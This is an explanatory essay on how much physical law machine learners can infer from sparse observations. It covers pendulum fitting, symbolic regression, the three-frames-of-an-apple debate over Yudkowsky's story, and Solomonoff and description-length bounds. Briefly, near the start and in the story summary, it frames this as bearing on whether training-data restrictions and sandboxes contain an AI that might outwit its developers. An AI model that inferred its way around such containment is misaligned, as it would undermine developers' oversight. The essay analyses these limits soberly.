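# How much physical law machine learning systems can recover from sparse observations

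## What recovering a physical law from data means

A physical law is a compact rule, usually an equation, that holds beyond the cases used to infer it. Recovering a law from data means inferring that rule from a record of a system's behaviour. Physicists did this by hand for centuries, and computer scientists have tried to automate it since the early days of artificial intelligence, as Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) recount in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*. The data are sometimes plentiful, but often they amount to a short table of measurements, one recording of a moving object or a few seconds of video. In those cases, it matters how little data a learner needs.

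The answer also matters to people who train AI systems under restrictions. A developer may leave a subject out of a system's training text, or run the system in a sandbox, a computing environment (possibly a simulated world) that limits what the system can observe and affect. Both precautions depend on the system knowing little about things it has seen little of. They would protect less than they appear to if a capable learner could rebuild a good part of physics from a few observations. However, if those observations lack the information needed to identify a law, a more intelligent system still could not recover it from them.

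### Constants, form and concept

"Recovering a law" can mean at least three things of very different difficulty, and a swinging pendulum shows all of them. For small swings, the period T (the time for one full swing back and forth) depends on the length L and on the acceleration due to gravity, g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Recovering constants means finding the missing numbers in an equation whose form is already known. A student who has the pendulum formula, for example, can find g by measuring the length L and the period T and calculating g = 4π²L/T². *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a paper on how neural networks estimate their own errors, simulates this exercise with ten timings per pendulum. Because g depends on the square of T, any percentage error in T doubles in g. A stopwatch error of 0.1 seconds on a two-second swing is 5 percent of T and produces a 10 percent error in g. Averaging ten timings reduces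 the error in g to about 3 percent.

A pendulum 25 centimetres long takes about one second to swing back and forth, a one-metre pendulum takes about two, and a four-metre pendulum takes about four. A learner that isn't given the formula has to discover from such measurements that the period grows as the square root of the length. Symbolic regression automates this kind of search. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, describe the task as finding a formula that connects the inputs to the output in each row of a table of numbers. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a formula whose form is fixed beforehand, such as a straight line, whereas symbolic regression also searches over forms, building candidates from sums, products, roots, sines and other operations.

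With real timings, the best-fitting power of L might be 0.497 instead of exactly one half, and a person or program has to decide that the true exponent is one half. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of step an intuitive leap and counts the inability to make it among the weaknesses of machine learning. That is too pessimistic about symbolic regression. Many symbolic regression programs, as Bartlett and colleagues note, penalise complicated formulas, and √L is simpler than L to the power 0.497. Such a program makes the leap by applying a preference for simplicity that the programmer built in, and the result can be wrong.

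The period is only a summary of the motion. The fuller law is a governing equation, the differential equation that determines how a system changes from moment to moment. For a frictionless pendulum at angle θ from the vertical it is

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. To find it, a learner would normally work from a trajectory, a record of the system's state over time, in this case the angle and its rate of change at a series of instants. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, write equations of this sort as a sum of terms, each multiplied by a coefficient. Picking the terms recovers the form, and estimating the coefficients recovers the constants. They keep the search for equations apart from the older "inverse problem", in which the scientist already knows the equation and wants only its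 unknown parameters.

Fitting a table of pendulum lengths and periods gives a value for g, but not yet the idea of gravity. That idea comes from proposing that whatever pulls the bob down also makes stones fall and holds the Moon in its orbit. Newton's argument for including the Moon depended crucially on the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens's precise pendulum measurement of g, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a pull that weakens with the square of the distance should be about 3,600 times weaker there than on the ground, and the Moon's acceleration is smaller than g by about that factor. The pendulum measurement became evidence about the Moon's orbit only when someone thought to compare the two accelerations.

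The mathematical form of a law can be found well before the concepts needed to state the law. When Newton revised his short tract on orbits, a forerunner of the *Principia*, he already had forces that fall off with the square of the distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* point out that he did not yet have the law of gravity, because he had not formulated the concept of mass.

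*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) argues that nobody can write an equation without concepts to put in it, or define the concepts clearly without equations that relate them. For example, a learner that already has the concept of gravitational acceleration, g, and keeps track of units needs no data to work out that the period of a pendulum of length L is proportional to √(L/g), because this is the only way to combine a length and an acceleration into a time. It then has to find only the factor of 2π.

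Choosing what to measure is part of the conceptual work. A camera filming a pendulum records pixels, and nothing in them identifies the angle as the quantity that matters. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021) stresses that several sets of variables can describe a pendulum equally well, and that most programs for modelling motion start with measurements of the relevant ones. A learner given a table of lengths and periods doesn't have to work out which quantities matter, which is a good deal of the physics.

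The dividing lines between the levels also change as the data cover a wider range of conditions. Gravitational acceleration, g, is constant on one laboratory bench but varies across the Earth according to a law of its own. In 1671 the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock lost two and a half minutes a day at Cayenne, near the equator, compared with Paris, which implies that gravity is about a third of one percent weaker at Cayenne. Lou and colleagues warn more generally that a coefficient in a narrow setting may turn out to be a structural relation once the conditions vary.

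### What "sparse" covers

People call observations sparse when they are few, noisy, limited to a narrow range, or missing something relevant. The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these problems often does not help with another.

Too many formulas fit when there are only a few measurements. A quadratic curve has three adjustable numbers, so it will pass through any three measurements of a pendulum's period, but it will usually miss the fourth. The standard protection is held-out data, meaning measurements that are left out while the formula is built and used afterwards to test it. With only three measurements, fitting the quadratic uses all of them and leaves none for the test.

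Noise is random error in the measurements, and its size matters only relative to the size of the signal. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated worlds for testing language models, sets the noise in its main experiments at 5 percent relative to the variance of the test particles' motion. Averaging reduces noise slowly, since ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. Noise also gets much worse when the law concerns acceleration, because the learner must then compute differences between positions that lie close together. In a video at 15 frames per second, with a random error of one centimetre in each position, an acceleration calculated from three successive frames has a typical error of about 5.5 metres per second squared, more than half of g.

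A narrow range is harder to notice, because the data can be both precise and abundant. An experimenter might have thousands of timings, all of pendulums between 95 and 105 centimetres long. Over that range, a straight line matches the true square-root curve to within about three ten-thousandths of a second. With a stopwatch error of 0.1 seconds, the experimenter would need roughly a hundred thousand timings to detect the curvature. A single timing of a four-metre pendulum would also reveal it, since the straight line predicts about five seconds and the square root predicts four. Lou and colleagues write that many applications are limited by the number of independent regimes, meaning distinct conditions, rather than by the volume of data.

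A learner that has only someone else's recording of a pendulum cannot test a longer one, which is one reason it matters whether a learner can choose its own experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Science-Gym, a benchmark that requires AI agents to design experiments and collect data before they infer an equation.

Missing variables cause the most serious errors, because more data of the same kind can make a wrong answer look more secure. De Silva and colleagues used balls dropped from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres up. Balls of different sizes and masses landed at different times, so a plain reading of the data supports Aristotle's view that falling speed depends on mass over Galileo's view that everything falls with the same acceleration. The air causes the difference, but a table of heights and times includes no variable for it. Newton had a similar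 problem when he tried to work out the law of fluid resistance from how a pendulum's swing dies down. The bob set the surrounding fluid moving to and fro, and the resistance depended on the bob's speed relative to that fluid, which he could not determine.

An unrecorded influence can also be mistaken for noise. Lou and colleagues point out that the mismatch left after a fit may be measurement error or a term missing from the equation, and its size alone is not enough to tell which.

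Real data often have several of these faults at once. Newton described such a case in a passage he added to his tract on orbits. Because the planets slightly disturb one another, anyone who calculates an orbit from just three sightings will obtain "as many ellipses differing from each other as there are trios of observations". He advised combining very many observations so that the errors would moderate one another.

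### Thinking of a law, ranking it and using it

One much-disputed claim is that a superintelligence would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, under consideration by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. A computational physicist who writes as titotal has tried to refute it. Having a theory "under consideration" is a weaker achievement than it may sound, because a system can consider a hypothesis without having grounds to rank it first.

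A learner can propose the right law immediately and still have no evidence for it. The usual way to make this distinction exact is with a prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose hypothesis A starts out a thousand times more probable than hypothesis B, and each new measurement is twice as probable under B. Ten measurements make the two roughly equally probable, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If every measurement is equally probable under both, the ratio stays at a thousand to one no matter how many measurements the learner receives.

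Early in the seventeenth century, Kepler proposed that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. By 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, and only two of them used Kepler's rule. All seven were about equally accurate, so accuracy gave astronomers no reason to prefer the rule.

A good fit is not enough to confirm a law, even if the formula also fits held-out data from the same narrow range. Participants at the Royal Society meeting behind Bartlett and colleagues' article emphasised that a formula that interpolates well between its data points may still behave absurdly outside their range. For example, a straight line fitted to the hundred thousand timings near one metre would pass every held-out test from that range but fail at four metres, so by the definition at the start it would be a curve-fit rather than a law.

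Knowing a correct law does not guarantee the further skill of using it for prediction. Newton had the law of universal gravitation and enough data, but he lacked the mathematics to derive the motion of the lunar apogee, the point of the Moon's orbit farthest from the Earth, which circles the Earth in about nine years. His calculation gave roughly half the observed rate, and the discrepancy remained until the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut resolved it two decades after Newton's death.

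Scientists can also make correct predictions before they understand the principle behind them. Wiemann and colleagues cite the Lorentz transformations, which relate measurements of space and time by observers in relative motion. Physicists used these equations to explain electromagnetic phenomena before Einstein recognised that they follow from a single principle, that the speed of light is the same for every observer. Their benchmark therefore scores a model's predictions separately from its explanation.

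### Discovery and recall

A language model trained on physics textbooks can write down T = 2π√(L/g) from five rows of pendulum data. It may have worked the formula out from the data, but more probably the column headings were enough for it to recall a formula it had met thousands of times, in which case the exercise tested its memory. To address this problem, Wiemann and colleagues built their benchmark from simulated "altered-physics worlds", whose laws deliberately differ from the real ones, so that the remembered textbook answer is wrong. Lou and colleagues recommend keeping test problems unpublished, which makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data.

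The line between discovery and recall is not sharp. A symbolic-regression program has not been trained on any text, but its programmer chooses the operations it can combine. If the law needs a sine or a square root that those operations cannot produce, the program will not find it. This choice reflects human knowledge of which functions tend to be useful in physics. Any report that a machine "discovered" a law should therefore state what the machine started with, including the variables, the operations and the preference for simplicity.

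For the safety questions, recalling a known law should count as much as discovering one. Picking the right law from a thousand familiar ones takes the answers to about ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, while finding it without such a list may take far more. A system that already knows physics could therefore learn a lot about its surroundings from data that would be useless to a system that doesn't.

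Several kinds of evidence address these questions. Mathematical results set limits on what any learner could extract from given data. Tests of equation-finding programs and of networks trained on recorded motion show what particular methods can recover, and at which of the three levels. Experiments by language models in worlds with altered physics give the cleanest test of whether a system can discover a law without recalling it. Studies of what models infer from incomplete training text, or from inside a sandbox, bear most directly on whether restricting a system's data restricts what it knows.

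## The argument about three frames of a falling apple

The claim that a superintelligence would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker. About once a second, one star becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people write down the sequence as bits. They soon notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and that the message roughly repeats after 16,384 bits. A picture 512 cells wide, with 32 bits per cell, would produce this pattern. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when the picture has 256 rows and 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte.

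After years of argument, two explanations remain: the picture is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, or a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224, but the students find no better explanation. A second picture arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any of the leading automata. Physicists then write equations for the movements. The third picture provides information about accelerations and leads to a major revision of the equations, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

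The people in the story stand for an AI system, and the senders of the message stand for its developers, whom the people eventually outwit. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" (one that reweighs its hypotheses perfectly after each observation) with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that it might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. He reasons that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it.

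Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data can teach anyone only so much. A learner cannot expect one more bit to remove more than half of the remaining probability, though a particular bit can remove more. Suppose that hypotheses holding 90 percent of a learner's probability predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. A 0 would remove 90 percent of the probability, but the learner gives it only a 10 percent chance. A 1 would remove just 10 percent. On average, the bit removes 18 percent. The average reaches 50 percent only when the learner considers both values equally likely.

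This limit is very generous. A 640 by 480 webcam frame, at three bytes per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames would allow 22 million halvings. However, Yudkowsky mentions two restrictions that matter much more in practice. A redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the learner considers probable. Most of the later argument is about whether the pixels of a falling apple correlate usefully with the law of gravity.

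### titotal's objections

In a 2023 reply, titotal takes the claim to be about deduction. On this reading, three frames would lead a superintelligence to rank Newton's law of gravitation near the top of its list, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would give general relativity a decent probability. A monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equations, titotal points out, and what matters is whether the knowledge gained could be used to achieve things. (That is a high standard even for a confirmed law. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, and forecasts become useless after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.)

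The film shows an apple accelerating downwards, and many things could cause that. The ground might exert a constant force on every object, or objects might carry some unseen charge that attracts them to it. Objects might accelerate by default when nothing stops them. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, and titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against it. This last step is weaker than the rest, because Ockham's razor penalises complicated descriptions and "very heavy" is a simple one. A learner that had hypothesised attraction between masses could reasonably consider how far the ground extends.

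Two falling apples attract each other, but so weakly that a film shows them falling side by side and even seems to be evidence against Newton. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, each accelerate towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared (m/s²). titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹², which is roughly the force in newtons and about 13 times too small for the acceleration. With the right figure, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and the two would take about 1.2 days to collide in a vacuum, instead of five. A webcam still could not detect the attraction. In the fifteenth of a second between the first frame and the third, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, billions of times stronger than the attraction.

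Averaging over a huge number of films might not help either, since one apple can alter the flow of air around the other and draw it in slightly. Separating that pull from gravity requires removing the air currents. Henry Cavendish did this in the 1790s with a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal doubts that such an experiment could happen by accident in front of a webcam, and concludes that a learner needs observations in which someone has isolated the relevant variable.

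titotal had also invited readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and to think about how a superintelligence might get general relativity out of them. Near the end of the essay comes the admission that both pictures are computer-generated. The apple is from an animated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and neither used Newtonian gravity or general relativity. A learner that inferred either law from these pictures would have been right about the universe but wrong about where the pictures came from.

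### What three frames can measure

Some simple arithmetic shows how little the motion itself reveals. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, so that the time between frames, dt, is 1/30 of a second, and the learner reads the apple's height in three successive frames as y₀, y₁ and y₂. Its estimate of the acceleration is

a = (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀)/dt²

A freely falling apple drops about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, and this difference is the only evidence of acceleration in the three positions. If each height has a typical random error σ and the frames are a time dt apart, the error in the acceleration is √6 σ/dt², because the three errors have weights of 1, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to six. An error of one millimetre in each height gives an error of about 2.2 m/s² in the acceleration, or 22 percent of g.

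To estimate the apple's acceleration in metres per second squared, the learner must know the frame rate and the size of the apple. Otherwise its answer is in pixels per frame squared, and it cannot tell a small apple close to the camera from a large one further away. Three heights are also too few to check that the acceleration is constant.

The learner also gains little information. Suppose it starts by treating every acceleration between zero and 100 m/s² as equally likely. A measurement with an error of 2.2 m/s² gives it about 3.5 bits. A wider starting range would add a few more, but the total would still be tiny compared with the millions of bits in the image files.

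Newton's law of gravitation differs from a constant pull in that gravity weakens with height, by about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s² per metre. To reduce an error of 2.2 m/s² to that size by averaging, the learner would need about 5 × 10¹¹ independent clips, or about 1,600 years of footage at a tenth of a second per clip.

Longer clips would help far more than extra ones. With 31 frames covering a full second of fall, the error in the acceleration drops to about 0.0045 m/s², and roughly two million clips would be enough if random error were the only problem. But by the end of that second the apple is moving at nearly ten metres per second, and air resistance reduces its acceleration by roughly a tenth of g. This is about 300,000 times the change the learner has to detect, and averaging does not remove it because it is nearly the same in every clip. The learner would need either a very accurate model of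 air resistance or clips filmed in a vacuum.

The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even smaller. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction to the apple's acceleration is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of g. Nearly all of this correction is constant throughout the fall, so a learner that estimates g from the film includes it in the estimate, and more film would not reveal it. Astronomers could tell the theories apart because they observed effects that were much easier to detect. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, though titotal gives 38 arcseconds. Light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

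The spaceship on titotal's list of alternatives would produce the same film as a planet. It could be a room far from any star or planet, with a rocket under the floor that accelerates it upwards at 9.8 m/s². When someone lets go of an apple, nothing pushes the apple any more, so it keeps the speed it had at that moment while the floor accelerates towards it. A camera on the wall accelerates with the room, so in its frames the apple accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s², whatever the apple's mass.

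The two cases differ in principle. Above a planet, the pull weakens with height, and two apples half a metre apart accelerate towards each other at about 8 × 10⁻⁷ m/s² because each falls towards the planet's centre. In the room, the apples fall along parallel lines and their acceleration hardly varies with height. These differences are at least hundreds of thousands of times too small to detect in three webcam frames.

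### What the rest of the picture might reveal

Defenders of the claim reply that the fall is the least informative part of the film. Einstein's equations fit on one line, and one defender guesses that a program stating general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte, while an image can hold megabytes. In their view, titotal treats the superintelligence like a student solving a mechanics problem, but it would use every pixel to work out what kind of world it is in.

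The comparison of sizes leaves out most of what the learner has to describe. To account for the pixels, it must describe not only the laws but also a camera, a lens, a planet with apples on it, and the position of this particular apple. These additional details take far more bits than the laws do. A learner that selects the shortest total description might therefore settle on somewhat more complicated laws if they allow a simpler description of the camera. The extra megabytes do not help if they mostly record the speckles on the apple's skin. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on reveals hardly more than a toy camera would.

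However, shadows and textures can reveal a good deal about space, and the two sides partly agree on this. titotal describes how a learner could discover the third dimension from two frames in which the apple has turned slightly. Marks near the middle of the red patch move further than marks near its edge, some disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions is a simple explanation for all these changes.

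Three-dimensional space gives the learner a reason to favour an inverse-square law. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. titotal asks why the learner should prefer this to an inverse cube or a logarithm. The geometry is a fair answer because it makes the correct law a natural guess, although nothing in three frames shows that gravity varies with distance.

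Light seems to provide more information. One commenter on *That Alien Message* listed what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the air's density, the rock's chemical composition, the camera's structure and the spectrum of the light source. Others have suggested that a learner could work out Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from those equations. But another commenter objected that a learner would already need to know about planets, minerals and optics to infer the items on the list.

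The camera also discards much of the evidence. It stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Each is a sum over a broad band of wavelengths, so many different spectra produce the same three numbers. The speed of light, which was central to Einstein's reasoning, can't be measured from the frames either, because light crosses a three-metre room in ten nanoseconds and the interval between two frames is about three million times longer.

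The argument by titotal assumes that a learner could make sense of the image file, and a contest inspired by the story offers some evidence on whether it could. In 2022 the organiser posted a file of unlabelled binary data and gave readers two weeks to work out what had produced it. The program that generated the file kept a queue of numbers, took two numbers x and y from the front, and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back. If a number had grown beyond 2 in size, the program instead halved it and returned it to the queue. According to the organiser's write-up, *alien message contest solution*, readers identified the number format, noticed local relationships between the numbers and worked out the complete rule in two days.

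This is a real success at recovering a rule from unfamiliar data, but the organiser considered the puzzle too easy. The file used a standard number format and recorded everything the program did from start to finish. The organiser suggests that a harder version would provide only some measurements from a much larger system. A film of an apple is data of that harder kind. Supporters have also cited a program that found equations of motion from recordings of real pendulums in 2009. That case is closer to the apple, but the program had far more than three frames.

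titotal argues that a learner that may be in a simulation should expect the physics that takes the least computation to produce what it sees, such as a constant downward pull. Critics respond that Ockham's razor favors laws that are short to state, even if they take a lot of computation. A more ambitious reply is that even a computer-generated apple is evidence about real physics. Someone made the image, so the learner must be in a universe whose laws allow for intelligent beings with computers, and a purely Newtonian universe might not allow for chemistry, let alone intelligent life.

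Yudkowsky describes a theoretical limit on how efficiently a learner could use its data. It would reach the limit by simulating every possible universe with simple physics and looking for the ones that contain its observations. The formal version is Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. This requires infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that not even a superintelligence will come close to that efficiency. The argument therefore concerns what an ideal reasoner might infer from the pixels, and it gives little reason to expect that any machine we could build would reach the limit.

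### Considering the theory and having grounds for it

The invisible attraction between apples, the accelerating room, Mercury's orbit and the animated apple all bear on whether three frames could confirm a theory of gravity. On that question, titotal is right by many orders of magnitude. But Yudkowsky did not say that the frames would confirm general relativity, or even make it the leading hypothesis. He implied that Newtonian mechanics would rank higher, which is reasonable if that means Newton's laws of motion with some constant force. The frames do not support Newton's law of gravitation.

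The length of the equations, the prior existence of Riemann's geometry and the naturalness of an inverse-square law bear on whether a learner would think of the right theory. An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), argues that thinking of it is not a trivial achievement. Singling out the correct hypothesis from 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A hunch needs those bits as much as a calculation does, because a brain without them has no way to pick the right candidate. Commenters on the essay objected that people sometimes guess correctly by luck, which is true, but here luck would succeed only once in 100 million attempts.

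The three-frame claim has a problem whether the machine can consider many theories or only a few. With enough computing power, the machine might list every law up to a certain length and keep them all under consideration. General relativity would then be on the list before the machine received any frames, so the apple would not have put it there. If the machine can consider only a few theories, something has to select general relativity from all the others. The few bits in the apple's motion cannot do this, because they fit Newton's theory, Einstein's theory and an accelerating rocket equally well. The selection would have to come from the rest of the picture or from information the machine already had. A language model trained on physics textbooks, for example, would have general relativity under consideration immediately, because the textbooks describe it.

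Einstein also relied on things he already knew. *Einstein's Speed* (2008), which Yudkowsky published the day before the story, describes him starting from the accelerating room. If nobody inside an enclosed room can tell acceleration from gravity, then gravity ought to be a kind of inertia, and the Earth should travel around the Sun along the nearest thing to a straight line in a curved spacetime. The ambiguity that stops a webcam from confirming Newton's theory was therefore also a clue to Einstein's. He could use it because he already had the conservation of energy and momentum, and special relativity, which he had built from Maxwell's equations. Yudkowsky's own explanation is that Einstein had learned from the known laws what a physical law tends to look like, and searched for a law of gravity with the same character.

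Einstein also used astronomical data, and more of it than Yudkowsky allows. He and Michele Besso tested an earlier version of the theory against Mercury's orbit in 1913, whereas the essay has him using the orbit only to check his final answer. The earlier version gave 18 arcseconds a century instead of 43, and Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning it.

General relativity may well be the simplest theory of gravity for someone with Einstein's background, but for a learner that has only three frames, flat space with a constant downward pull is shorter to write down and fits just as well. A film of one apple also can't show that objects of different materials fall at the same rate. Einstein knew this from careful experiments, and it makes it plausible to explain gravity by the shape of spacetime instead of by a force on each object.

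## How many noisy measurements single out a formula

A constant downward pull and general relativity fit three frames of film equally well, but noisy measurements rarely produce an exact tie. Usually a longer formula fits a little better, and the learner has to decide whether the better fit justifies the extra length. Information theory measures fit and length in the same unit, so it can be used to estimate how many measurements it takes to single out a given formula.

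### The length of a formula and the length of its errors

Suppose someone wants to send a table of pendulum timings to a colleague in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit every timing in full, or transmit a formula and the correction each timing needs. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed for the formula and its constants plus the number needed for the corrections. The best hypothesis has the smallest total.

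Pendulums between 25 centimetres and four metres long have periods between about one and four seconds. A timing recorded to the nearest hundredth of a second is one of 300 values, which takes 8.2 bits to send. If the stopwatch error is 0.1 seconds, sending a correction to the right formula's prediction takes only about 5.4 bits, a saving of nearly 2.9 bits per timing. By the ninth timing, a 25-bit formula would therefore have saved more bits than it took to send. A short formula can do this with so little data because the sender transmits it only once but saves bits on every timing.

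With a stopwatch error of 0.3 seconds, the saving drops to about 1.3 bits, and it takes about twenty timings before including the formula shortens the message. With fewer timings, the shortest message contains no formula, so noise pushes the learner towards hypotheses that are too simple. The method also discourages hypotheses that are too complex. A curve with one constant for every timing needs no corrections, but its constants take up about as much space as the timings they replace.

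*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains why compression and prediction are related. An outcome with probability p takes about log(1/p) bits to write down. If the learner's prior gives shorter formulas more weight, the formula that needs the fewest total bits to describe both itself and the data is therefore also the most probable one given the data. Many researchers use natural logarithms and count in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

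A preference for short formulas can determine which formula is selected when the data barely distinguish the candidates. For example, timings of pendulums between 95 and 105 centimetres long fit a square root, c√L, and a straight line, a + bL, almost equally well. But the line has an extra constant, which adds a penalty of about half the natural logarithm of the number of timings, or 2.3 nats for a hundred of them. If the penalty for a square root is no larger than the penalty for an addition, the square root, which is the correct law, scores better almost entirely because of its shorter formula. It would also score better if the true law were a straight line.

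### The ideal learner and its error bound

Solomonoff induction, the ideal method Yudkowsky had in mind, applies this preference to every computer program that could have produced the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains this weight as the chance of generating the program by flipping a coin for each bit. The learner drops the programs that contradict the data and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest.

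Solomonoff proved a limit on the total error of these predictions. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives it for sequences of bits:

Σ E[(M − μ)²] < (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Here μ is the true probability that the next bit is a 1, and M is the learner's estimate. E is the average over the sequences the true law could produce, and the sum runs over all predictions, however many there are. K(μ) is the true law's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

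The learner gives the true law a weight of at least about 2 to the power −K(μ), so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence is at least that fraction of the true probability. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the true law's by at most K(μ) ln 2 nats. Each prediction that differs from the true probability adds, on average, at least twice the square of the difference to this excess, so the expected sum of squared differences is at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2. For a law with a 1,000-bit program, this limit is about 347, and the learner's probabilities would be off by more than 0.1 on fewer than 35,000 bits on average.

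The millions of bits in a webcam frame don't by themselves support the three-frame claim, because K(μ) covers the camera and the speckles on the apple as well as the physical law. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives the example of a learner that repeatedly sees the same picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The general bound allows the learner up to a million errors. A finer bound, which accounts for what the learner has already seen, allows only a small constant number after the first picture, so nearly all the errors come from learning what the picture looks like.

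The bound limits the total error but does not guarantee that the next prediction will be good. No one can run the method exactly, because no program can compute the weights. Switching programming languages changes every program's length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates between them. That constant hardly matters for a long record but can outweigh everything else in a short one. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* acknowledges that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary, and recommends giving the learner all existing scientific knowledge first. For sparse observations, the theory is therefore much more informative about a learner with a background theory than about one that starts from nothing.

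Finally, the bound applies to predictions and does not guarantee that the learner will find the true equation. A learner could predict the timings of pendulums about one metre long almost perfectly while dividing its weight between a square root, a straight line and many other curves. If all its data come from pendulums of about that length, the bound does not cover its predictions for a four-metre one.

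### When the true formula stops winning

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) studied when the true formula has the shortest description in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*. They drew two formulas at random from a prior that matches how often each operation occurs in a collection of existing equations. They then generated datasets of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 points from each formula, with two input variables between −2 and 2, and added varying amounts of noise.

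Their program, the Bayesian machine scientist, stores a formula as a tree of operations. It repeatedly proposes a small change, such as swapping an operation or adding a term, and accepts or rejects it based on how it affects the description length. Over time, the program samples formulas roughly in proportion to their probability given the data. The researchers counted the true formula as learnable from a dataset if the program found no formula with a shorter description length.

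One of the formulas was tested on 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. The true formula always ranked first while the noise was below about 0.6, in the units of the formula's output. Above that level, a wrong formula ranked first for some datasets, and above about 2 this happened for virtually all of them. The change was abrupt. Trivial formulas, such as a constant, hardly appeared below a noise of 2, but above about 3 most of the formulas that the program visited were trivial or very simple. With larger datasets, the change came at higher noise.

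With little noise, the program's chosen formula predicted new data about as well as possible given the noise, while a small neural network stopped improving because it could not interpolate accurately between the points. The program's predictions were worst, relative to the noise, near the noise level where the formula became unlearnable. With a lot of noise, the program no longer found the true formula but still predicted nearly as well as possible, because the noise caused almost all of the error. Good predictions on noisy data are thus weak evidence that a learner has found the law.

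A comparison between the true formula and a constant gives a good estimate of where the change happens. For N measurements, a formula with k constants and a typical error s has a description length of about

(N/2) ln s² + ((k + 1)/2) ln N + the formula's own length

plus terms that are the same for every formula. The extra 1 is for the noise level, which the learner must also estimate. The true formula leaves only the noise, with variance s². A constant leaves the noise and the whole signal, with variance s² + δ², where δ is the spread of the true formula's values. If the true formula is longer than the constant by Δ nats, the two totals are equal when

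(N/2) ln(1 + δ²/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N

The left side is what the true formula saves on errors, and the right side is what it costs in length and extra constants. Solving for the noise gives the threshold:

s = δ / √(e^(2Δ/N) · N^((k−1)/N) − 1)

Suppose a signal has a spread of 1, the true formula has three constants, and the gap is 20 nats, so a constant function starts out about 500 million times more probable than the true formula. With 100 measurements, the true formula has an extra penalty of 24.6 nats, so each measurement has to offset about a quarter of a nat. This is possible with noise up to about 1.25, which is larger than the signal's spread. With ten measurements, each has to offset 2.2 nats, and the noise limit falls to about 0.11.

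The same equation gives the smallest number of measurements for each noise level:

| Noise as a fraction of the signal's spread | Nats saved per measurement | Measurements needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.053 | about 500 |
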